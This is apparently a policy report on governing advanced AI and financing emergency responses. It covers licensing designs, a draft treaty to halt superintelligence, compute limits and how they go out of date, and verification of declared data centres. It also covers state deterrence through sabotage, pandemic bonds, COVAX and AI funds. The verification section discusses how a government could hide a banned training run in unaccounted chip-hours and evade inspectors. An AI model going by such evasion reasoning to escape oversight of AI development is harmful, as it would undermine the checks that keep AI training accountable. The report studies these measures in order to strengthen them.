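Belfield thinks suppliers are in a strong position. He reports that the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control club, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The coalition therefore has a powerful reward to offer, but the joint project could make it less appealing. China would have to accept chip controls from rivals that were jointly training the world's most capable models, and Belfield places agreements with adversaries last in his plan for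 the project. The Soviet Union objected to a similar sequence in 1946.

Belfield also argued that governments had already taken the first steps, including a US executive order requiring companies to report the largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Belfield expected the full set of institutions to take years or decades to set up.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

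In 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a much stricter design at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Readers who think the chance is far smaller will find the sacrifices hard to accept.

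The United States and China would form the treaty's first Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the system day to day. In urgent cases, its director could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would avoid waiting for every member to ratify a new limit.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing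 models.

Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. According to the draft's notes, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China is already building its own supply chain. Taiwan could take part without being a formal member, just as it already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

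A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish a similar veto in 1946. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the technical body's information and protecting their right to gather intelligence.

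It also lets any member act without the Council's approval as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project or destroy its chips by military force, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed one of its data centres.

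The limits on research are the most unusual part. Governments would prohibit or closely monitor research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across many small sites, or improve AI chips. National agencies would keep in touch with researchers in related fields, and inspectors could interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to track. But millions of people have some relevant skill, and according to the draft's notes, a few of them could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers without anyone noticing.

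Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and openness between countries.

A country could also copy only the licensing part of these designs. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a national regulator that would license large training runs, data centres and applications built on licensed models. The regulator would automatically approve any application that did not make the model significantly more capable. The table compares what would need a licence under each design.

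| Design | Training compute | Hardware | Rule above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | About 1,000 advanced chips | Licence |
| Belfield | 10²⁶ FLOP at first | Large data centres | Notice to government, and later perhaps approval |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s | Licence |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | Joint approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ |

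### What inspectors could observe

Inspectors would have to determine whether declared data centres were doing what their owners claimed, and whether anyone was hiding other data centres.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Enforcing their limit of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, police work and people willing to report a hidden site.

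*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical methods for checking what the chips at a declared site have been doing. Security features inside a chip could keep a protected record of its work. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, so inspectors could check it against the declared work. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place, while inspectors repeated small parts of the declared work on computers they trusted.

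The last method resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material and has a similar weakness. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its records account for 6.5 million. The missing 700,000, less than 10 per cent of the total, may be repairs and idle time. But at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, they would also be enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft treaty bans.

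Baker and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. These methods need little new technology and could start soonest, but their value depends on someone talking or making a mistake. The technical methods would give stronger evidence, but a determined government could probably evade them until engineers had built and tested much better versions. Baker and colleagues studied only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism does not apply to a cluster of 16 chips.

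*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that verifying many agreements is likely to be feasible, even soon, if governments have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate to some degree. But most of the methods it reviews need years of research first. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the site or make sure that chips were switched off.

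Inspectors cannot tell from energy use and chip records whether a model is dangerous. They need to test the model, and they must know that the version they test is the one the company uses. Even perfect verification of a compute limit would not show whether the limit was set at the right level.

### Why compute limits go out of date

Regulators can check a compute limit before training starts, but as algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute and stay below a fixed limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, after three years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 5 × 10²³.

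The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would then need to train an equally capable model. It uses the draft's assumption about chip speed and ignores memory limits.

| Efficiency gain each year | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 months |
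| 9 times | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 100 days |
| 50 times | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 hours |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others studied 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar range of about two to six. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running openly available models fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but this figure is for running models, not training them.

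*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher central estimate, a factor of six a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The calculation treats a model's capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by 0.297 a year and *k* is 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing *k*. If *k* were 0.27 instead, the factor would be only three. For models with the best algorithms, the central estimate is nine, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60.

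Algorithmic progress may also not come at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to one change in model design, the switch to the transformer. Another such discovery could make a compute limit obsolete before regulators had time to change it. Progress was much slower at very small scales than at large ones, so small clusters may benefit more slowly than the table suggests, although the small experiments used far less compute than any proposed limit.

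Belfield wants the limit to rise so that it covers only the few largest models, while Scher and colleagues expect that regulators will need to lower it. Raising it makes sense if regulators mainly want to examine the newest and least understood models. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they have to lower the limit as that ability becomes cheaper to develop.

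A single limit on training compute cannot for long identify both new frontier models and models with dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If training efficiency also triples each year, the gap between the largest run and the compute needed for a fixed ability widens fifteenfold a year, or about 3,400-fold over three years. Regulators could set separate limits for new frontier models and dangerous abilities, but the lower limit would eventually cover training on computers that many people own. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

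### Do licences protect the largest companies?

Small developers worry that licences will protect the companies that can already afford them. Belfield replies that only about five to ten companies can train frontier models, and that the cost of complying would be a small part of their budgets. A licensing threshold that exempted everyone else would not raise costs for start-ups that train smaller models.

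His reply depends on the limit staying high. Suppose renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and a licence application costs $1 million. At the speed assumed in the table, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, so the application would add less than 2 per cent to the cost. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the example limit that Trager and colleagues use, would cost about $700,000, and the application would more than double that.

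*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in compute drove most progress at the frontier, so the largest companies have a strong advantage even without licences. But it also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. An unusually efficient newcomer could therefore challenge a richer company, but a costly licence might stop it. Regulators could reduce this risk by charging small developers less and keeping companies from writing the rules alone. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal votes.

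### Models that anyone can download

A licence gives a regulator power over a company before it releases a model, but withdrawing the licence does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The draft treaty accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models already in circulation, and its limit on further training is meant only to prevent large changes to them.

Supporters can reply that someone has to train an open model first, usually in a large data centre. A regulator can require a licence at that stage and refuse permission to release the weights. This is a good answer if every country able to train such a model belongs to the system. If one does not, its companies can publish a model that developers in certified countries can download for free.

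### Secrets and coercion

Companies and governments fear that inspectors will steal their methods, so Trager and colleagues would leave most of the sensitive information with national regulators. An international body could estimate the efficiency of a country's algorithms from the compute and test results of its models, without seeing the algorithms. But some good safety standards require knowledge of the latest methods, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the leading states would always share it.

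The draft treaty would require much more trust, because American and Chinese inspectors would each see the other country's training code. It forbids them to take away data or storage devices, but an expert could still remember a useful idea. Baker and colleagues hope that technology will let inspectors confirm facts about a model without reading its code. Until such tools are ready, better verification will usually expose more secrets.

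Coercion is a harder objection to answer, because a country with no chip industry might have to accept standards written by the countries that control the supply, or do without advanced chips. Trager and colleagues would give countries outside the frontier seats on the IAIO's board and help them meet the standards cheaply. This would make membership fairer, especially if certification guaranteed access to chips. The draft treaty offers other countries much less influence, because the United States and China would begin as the only members of the Council. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and even attack.

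The treaty's supporters believe superintelligence would endanger everyone. That would be a reason to prevent anyone from building it, but not to let two governments alone decide what counts as a violation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats countries unequally, but its members without nuclear weapons at least agreed to join.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats between states instead of a common licensing system. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, which could mean anything from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

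Deterrence has a practical advantage in that governments can threaten each other without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those centres to avoid mistakes. Countries would also track chips and protect models to keep both from terrorists.

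A threat works only if both sides judge the danger in roughly the same way. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's success at 100 and the downside of sabotage, including retaliation, at 15. It thinks sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the government thinks the project has more than a 30 per cent chance of success, since 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If the true chance is 40 per cent but the government's spies estimate 20, it will not act. If they overestimate the chance, it may start a war over a project that was likely to fail.

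Precedents for sabotage include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear plants in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be much riskier, so a threat to do so might be less believable.

Deterrence and licensing also overlap more than their supporters suggest. The draft treaty allows sabotage when inspections and sanctions fail, while Hendrycks and colleagues want chip tracking and more openness about data centres. A treaty would give governments an agreed limit and a way to ask questions before attacking, whereas under deterrence alone each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

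## Emergency money and shared supplies for biotechnology and AI, 2020 to 2026

Licences and inspections may prevent some disasters, but they do little to help a country once a disaster has begun. The country then needs vaccines, computing power or cash when many others want them too. Most of the evidence on how to supply them comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out late and a global vaccine-buying scheme lacked the money to order early.

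### What existing biotech funds pay for

The World Bank already lends for biotechnology. In April 2018 India agreed to borrow $125 million from the Bank to develop its biopharmaceutical and medical device industry. BioSpectrum India's *India, World Bank to invest into Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2018) lists a five-year grace period and a 19-year maturity for the loan. If India repaid the principal in equal parts over the remaining 14 years, it would owe about $8.9 million a year plus interest.

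India can afford that, but poorer countries may struggle with similar loans. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that experts expect development banks to become the main foreign source of money for national health systems as rich governments cut health aid. Critics in the article warn that countries will replace grants with debt, often on unpublished terms.

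Other bodies give grants. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for early vaccine research and the first batches for trials. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, also encourages manufacturers to expand production. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps countries prepare for outbreaks. Ghana is using the fund's support to prepare better for health emergencies, according to *The Pandemic Fund 2026 2nd Quarter Newsletter* (Pkhakadze, 2026).

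The Center for Global Development proposed a Research Ventures Fund that would have added about $1 billion in research grants over three years. Of the $335 million a year, IDA would have provided $150 million, donors $110 million, and the World Bank's other lending arms the rest from their income. The bank had not funded research reliably. It gave the crop research network CGIAR $100 million a year as recently as 2011, then cut this to $30 million as its own income fell. A separate fund would have made such cuts harder, but it would have relied on the same donors and income.

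The Tony Blair Institute's *Banking on Bio* (2021) proposed that rich democracies build biobanks, which store tissue samples and medical data for research, and bioreactors, the tanks that grow ingredients for vaccines. It cited an estimate that an RNA vaccine plant needs between a thirty-fifth and a twentieth of the upfront capital of a conventional one. By that estimate, an RNA plant might cost $6 million to $10 million where a conventional one would cost $200 million. A development bank can pay for construction, but the plant also needs customers between pandemics, so the institute suggested that buyers commit in advance to yearly flu vaccines.

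Existing funds therefore do much of what a World Bank for biotech might do in ordinary times, though often with too little money. They are weakest at the start of a pandemic, when a buyer has to pay for vaccines that may never work. According to *Financing Vaccine Equity* (Agarwal and Reed, 2022), the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would not finance Covid vaccines that regulators had not yet authorised. A new bank with the same lending rules would not solve this problem.

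### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank had tried to arrange emergency money before Covid. After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, it created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. In July 2017 the facility obtained up to $425 million of insurance for the poorest countries, mostly through bonds. Investors lent the bank money and received interest, but in a severe enough outbreak the bank would keep some or all of their money and give it to the affected countries. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, provided the rest of the coverage through similar contracts.

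An independent company, AIR Worldwide, decided whether an outbreak qualified. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, counted over a rolling period.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that could borrow from the IBRD or IDA.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
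- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The official start date was 31 December 2019, according to Euromoney, so the 12 weeks ended on 23 March 2020. On 9 April AIR ruled that the growth condition had still not been met. By then Covid had killed about 100,000 people worldwide, Gulf Times reported. AIR needed two weeks of data to calculate growth for a single week, and then three days to publish the result, so it did not report until 16 April that the outbreak had met the last condition on 31 March.

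The reinsurers' $63.34 million arrived on 24 April and the bondholders' $132.51 million on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. The bank finished transferring the money by 30 September. The poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak qualified and 35,195 by 24 April, according to the World Bank (2020).

The payment was also small. Of the $425 million, $275 million was mainly for influenza, and only a sixth of that could go to a coronavirus. The other $150 million was fully available, so the maximum payment was about $196 million, however bad the pandemic became. Divided among 64 countries, it averaged $3.1 million each.

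Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, so they eventually got back $1.83 for every dollar. That was a good return, but a lucky one, because the bonds expired in July 2020. The riskier bonds paid investors 11.5 percentage points above a standard interest rate, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). At that rate, investors would break even if they lost everything about once in nine years.

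An earlier Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018, but the insurance paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in one country, which did not meet its conditions. The facility also had a small cash reserve, which a committee could spend without waiting for those conditions to be met. The facility gave $61.4 million from this reserve to fight the epidemic and a smaller outbreak before it, and released the money within days of the committee's approval.

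The conditions are strict because investors will not insure against an event that the World Bank can define as it likes. But a response that depends on speed cannot wait for 12 weeks and hundreds of deaths. Such bonds would be better suited to the later costs of a pandemic, such as lost tax revenue, with cash available for the first response.

### Why COVAX bought late

In April 2020 CEPI, Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the children's agency UNICEF started COVAX to buy Covid vaccines for the world. They aimed to supply up to two billion doses by the end of 2021. Lower-income countries would receive 950 million free, enough for about 20 per cent of their people. Richer countries could buy another 950 million, and 100 million would go to refugees and others governments might not reach.

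COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses by 30 December 2021, according to the Press Herald (2022). Lower-income countries had received 830 million, or 88 per cent of their target (Gavi, 2023). But more than 309 million of COVAX's doses, a third of the year's total, came in December (Press Herald, 2022), a year after rich countries had begun vaccinating.

COVAX could legally order a vaccine before regulators approved it, but it lacked the money to order much. It had $300 million in June 2020. By that December, when it had $2 billion, rich countries had already placed many of their orders. Its funding reached about $10 billion only in June 2021. Albert Bourla, the head of the vaccine maker Pfizer, said he had urged other governments to order but had already allocated the doses by the time they did.

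Agarwal and Reed studied 367 contracts between governments and vaccine makers to estimate how much late orders delayed deliveries. After allowing for differences between vaccines and between richer and poorer countries, they found that each month's delay in signing a contract was associated with a 0.43-month delay in the first delivery. Low-income countries signed five months later than rich ones on average, which would explain 2.2 months of their extra wait. They waited another 1.4 months for reasons unrelated to when they ordered, such as export restrictions. Late orders therefore accounted for about 60 per cent of the delay, and about 75 per cent for contracts signed in 2021, when the market was more crowded.

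The result is plausible, but there is little evidence from the poorest countries, which had signed only eight contracts. The study had to leave out half of these because no doses had arrived. Agarwal and Reed also acknowledge that if poorer countries had ordered sooner, rich ones might have outbid them. But they note that early orders can persuade companies to expand their factories, and that prices stayed steady or fell in 2021 as orders increased.

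Ordering vaccines early did not guarantee their delivery. In June 2020 COVAX's backers agreed to buy vaccines from the Serum Institute of India, but in April 2021 a severe wave of Covid led the Indian government to stop most vaccine exports. COVAX then cut its target for the year from two billion doses to 930 million, according to Health Policy Watch. Part of the problem was that COVAX had relied so heavily on factories in one country.

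When vaccine supplies improved, some countries had too few staff and refrigerators to use them. At the beginning of 2022, 34 of the lower-income countries in COVAX had vaccinated less than 10 per cent of their people. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 with billions of dollars unspent, according to Down To Earth (2023). By then it had delivered nearly two billion doses. Researchers at Imperial College London, commissioned by COVAX, estimated that its vaccines prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022.

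### What a lender of last resort for vaccines would need

The failures of the pandemic bonds and COVAX suggest that an emergency lender needs money before the crisis, a simple rule for releasing it and a claim on supplies. Agarwal and Reed propose a $20 billion credit line to address the shortage of early money. A buyer acting for poorer countries could draw on it from "day zero", such as the day the WHO declares a pandemic. The money would not have to sit in an account between pandemics, but lenders would need to know in advance who would repay them.

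Rich governments could make legally binding promises to repay the loan. They already do something similar for routine vaccines, through a fund that sells bonds backed by donors' pledges. Those pledges stood at $8 billion in June 2021. Poorer countries could guarantee the debt together, although many would have little money to spare in a pandemic. Investors could carry the risk through a new kind of pandemic bond. Or a development bank could lend from its own resources and ask its members to replace any losses. Under the IBRD's 18 per cent rule, a $20 billion loan would require $3.6 billion of equity.

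Donors' pledges are the closest thing to the good collateral that Bagehot's rule requires for a loan. Vaccines that a buyer gives away earn nothing, and a vaccine that fails in trials has no resale value, so the pledges have to serve as collateral. But donors might hesitate to sign them, because they would be financing a rival buyer for vaccines their own citizens wanted.

The Center for Global Development's *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays in Pandemics* supports a similar credit line and would also negotiate contracts with vaccine makers in advance. It estimates that Covid cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2024, so preventing 1 per cent of such a loss would be worth $138 billion. An effective credit line would therefore save far more than it cost, but the estimate is not evidence that this one would be effective. In the Center's comparison of 126 economies, those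 that vaccinated faster lost less output, but the link was not statistically significant once researchers controlled for income.

A simple trigger will sometimes release money for an outbreak that fades. Suppose a lender spends $500 million at each of ten alarms, and only one outbreak becomes a pandemic. The lender would waste $4.5 billion, which is a lot for a health agency but little compared with $138 billion. It could limit the waste by releasing a small sum at the first alarm and more as the evidence improves.

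Gavi now has a small version of such a lender. Its First Response Fund can provide up to $500 million, including for vaccines still in development. In 2024 it bought mpox vaccines within 40 days of the WHO's emergency declaration. In May 2026 it offered $40 million to help manufacturers prepare to produce a vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, before anyone knew which candidate would work. It offered another $10 million for the wider response, according to Gavi (2026). The $50 million total was the most Gavi's chief executive could approve without asking the board.

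Responding to a full pandemic would require far more money than the First Response Fund has. Gavi cites an estimate of $50 billion to $100 billion, at least 100 times the size of the fund. Gavi would probably manage some of that money, so it has a reason to favor a high estimate, but even the $20 billion in Agarwal and Reed's proposal is 40 times what the fund has. The World Bank has begun discussions about day-zero financing.

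Money alone cannot buy doses already promised to other buyers. A lender can stockpile vaccines for known diseases. In August 2026, for example, Gavi paid $7 million, or $100 a dose, to send 70,000 doses of an existing Ebola vaccine from a global reserve to the Democratic Republic of Congo (Gavi 2026). Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a disease that has not yet appeared, so a lender would have to reserve factory space or a share of future production.

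### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to make vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, companies that joined the system would sign contracts to give the WHO a share of these products.

*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, quotes the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its production as it was made. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would thus offer the WHO 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The agreement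 would reserve this supply for the WHO, so it would not have to compete for doses as COVAX did.

Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. They missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. The main dispute is over what companies must promise before they can use a pathogen's genetic sequence.

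Rich countries want to let people read the sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that the WHO could not collect a share of the vaccines from a company it could not identify. Supporters of open access can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genome and vaccine designers started work within days. This is a strong argument against making companies negotiate for each sequence, but a weaker one against asking them to register and accept standard terms, which might take minutes.

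The African Group's proposal would let states or regions keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional centre that held them and another with the WHO (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*). The European Union's proposal also includes binding contracts and a network of laboratories that the WHO would coordinate, but it differs on who would hold the material, the conditions for using it, and when a company would start to owe something in return (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO to negotiate with each company.

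Two weeks of talks to finalise the WHO pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators reported significant progress on access and the sharing of benefits. They planned more sessions for January, February and March, and still hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

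Even a finished annex might not prevent a repeat of India's export ban. A contract with the WHO binds the manufacturer, but the host country's government can still stop the shipment. The WHO would be safer with suppliers in several countries, which is also a reason for a development bank to finance factories in countries that have none.

### A fund for countries without AI

Most proposals for an international AI fund are about long-term access rather than emergencies. In 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a Global Fund for AI, which would collect money, computing time or data from governments and companies and share them with countries that lacked them. The advisers wanted to guarantee at least enough access for local researchers to adapt and test models for their own needs, but did not expect every country to build a frontier model.

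UN Secretary-General António Guterres later proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion. He promoted it at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, but the hosts' declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. Governments had also discussed sharing advanced chips within a region. The UN already supports 27 AI training and research centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026). Divided equally among them, $3 billion would provide about $111 million each.

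The same $3 billion could finance much more as capital for a bank, but only for some purposes. A fund that gave it away as computing time, at $2.50 an hour for each advanced chip, could rent about 137,000 chips for one year before the money ran out. A bank that kept it as paid-in capital and followed the IBRD's 18 per cent rule could support up to $16.7 billion of loans. A new bank without reserves or a record would probably have to be more cautious, even if members also promised callable capital. If it applied the rule at 30 per cent, it could lend $10 billion.

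Borrowers would have to repay the $10 billion, so the help they receive would be the interest they save. If they would otherwise pay 9 per cent and the bank charged 5, they would save $400 million a year. Over ten years, with $10 billion of loans outstanding throughout, they would save $4 billion, and the bank would still have its capital if its income had covered its costs and losses. This is better than a single round of grants for projects that can repay, but a project that cannot would still be left in debt.

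| Need | Income to repay a loan | Suitable finance |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine plant with long-term orders | Sales | Loan |
| Regional data centre | Fees from universities, companies and ministries | Loan, if enough users can pay |
| Vaccines ordered before approval | None if the doses are free or the vaccine fails | Credit line that donors guarantee |
| Disease surveillance | None | Grant |
| Data and safety tests in local languages | Little | Grant |
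| Training for engineers and regulators | None directly | Grant |

A government can repay a loan for any of these from taxes, as it might for a school. But a poor country has little reason to borrow for work that mostly benefits others. If its laboratories detect a new virus early, every country gains, but its own taxpayers owe the interest. Local testing of AI has the same problem. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist on the UN's AI panel, told the Barbados summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a country tested models in these languages, companies could use the results to improve their products without paying it.

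If a World Bank for AI copied the IBRD too closely, it would serve these needs worst. It could add a separate arm for grants, like IDA, but donors would have to keep replenishing its funds.

### What an emergency lender for AI would supply

An emergency lender for AI would serve a different purpose from Guterres's fund. Suppose a cyberattack disables the data centres that a small country uses for hospital records and tax collection. The country might need somewhere else to run its systems, experts to find out what happened and money for repairs. The World Bank and the IMF can already lend the money, and a central bank can help a local bank that runs short of cash. A specialist lender would therefore add most by supplying computing power and experts.

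Computing power is hard to store. A vaccine or a tonne of reactor fuel will keep for years, but unused chip time is lost, and newer chips soon make old ones less useful. At $2.50 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle would waste about $219 million a year. The lender could instead pay data centres for the right to take over some of their chips in an emergency. At a tenth of the normal rent, that right would cost about $22 million a year, and other customers could use the chips in the meantime.

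The data centres would have to be in several countries, because a government might refuse to let foreigners use scarce chips in a crisis, much as India kept its vaccines. A country might also need the reserve because the government hosting its usual chips had cut it off, in which case a reserve in the same place would be useless.

The lender could adapt its eligibility rules from those of the IAEA's fuel bank. The rule against covering technical failures would be too strict for AI, since a country may need help with a technical failure. The rule against helping countries under investigation would be more useful, because a borrower could use emergency chips to train a dangerous model. The lender could reduce this risk by running only agreed services, such as hospital systems, and by stopping access when the emergency ended.

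Incident teams would be cheaper. A hundred engineers at $400,000 each, including travel and equipment, would cost $40 million a year. They could isolate infected computers, preserve evidence and help restore services. But a government might not want foreigners to examine its networks, especially if they came from countries that spied on it. It would be more likely to accept a team if it had approved the members and agreed on their access before the emergency. The team would also need help from the company whose AI was involved, since the company might have the only records of what the system had done.

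### Would it rescue reckless companies?

If an international body pays for the damage after an AI accident, companies may take less care to prevent one, which is the moral hazard that critics see in bank rescues. Suppose a company's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $8 million would halve that chance. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the measure would save it $10 million on average, more than the measure costs. If a rescue fund covered 40 per cent of the damage, the company would save only $6 million on average and would do better to skip the measure.

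The lender can avoid part of the problem by helping victims instead of companies. It would restore the hospital's systems but let the developer's shareholders lose their money. This is harder if the hospital depends on the developer's model, because the company's collapse would hurt patients too. Regulators face a similar problem with large banks, and sometimes keep a failed bank running under new managers while its owners take the losses. An AI regulator could do the same only if it had arranged in advance to get the model's weights and the staff and computers to run it.

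Helping only victims still leaves a moral hazard if the company never pays for the damage. The lender would have to recover its costs from the developer afterwards or charge developers beforehand according to their risk. Charging beforehand would raise money more reliably, but nobody has enough experience of serious AI accidents to set accurate prices, and a company that had paid might feel entitled to a rescue. Recovering costs afterwards would punish the responsible company, if investigators could identify it.

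Small countries have a particular interest in that second approach. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent, a system that acts on its own, hacked a Barbadian bank, and she thought it should. To enforce that, Barbados would need a court with power over the foreign company, or a lender large enough to make it pay.

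## What governments have created and refused, 2023 to December 2026

Governments have adopted few of the designs researchers proposed. The European Union enforces its own AI law, but as of December 2026 no worldwide body could inspect an AI company, license a model or punish a country for what its companies built. Governments had created a scientific panel and an annual discussion at the UN, a network of national testing institutes, and a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation. The United States opposed anything stronger, while China wanted more international governance, but on terms that suited it.

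### A panel and a dialogue instead of an agency

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not create an organisation. The month before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed the UN's AI Advisory Body to study how the world might govern AI. Its members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

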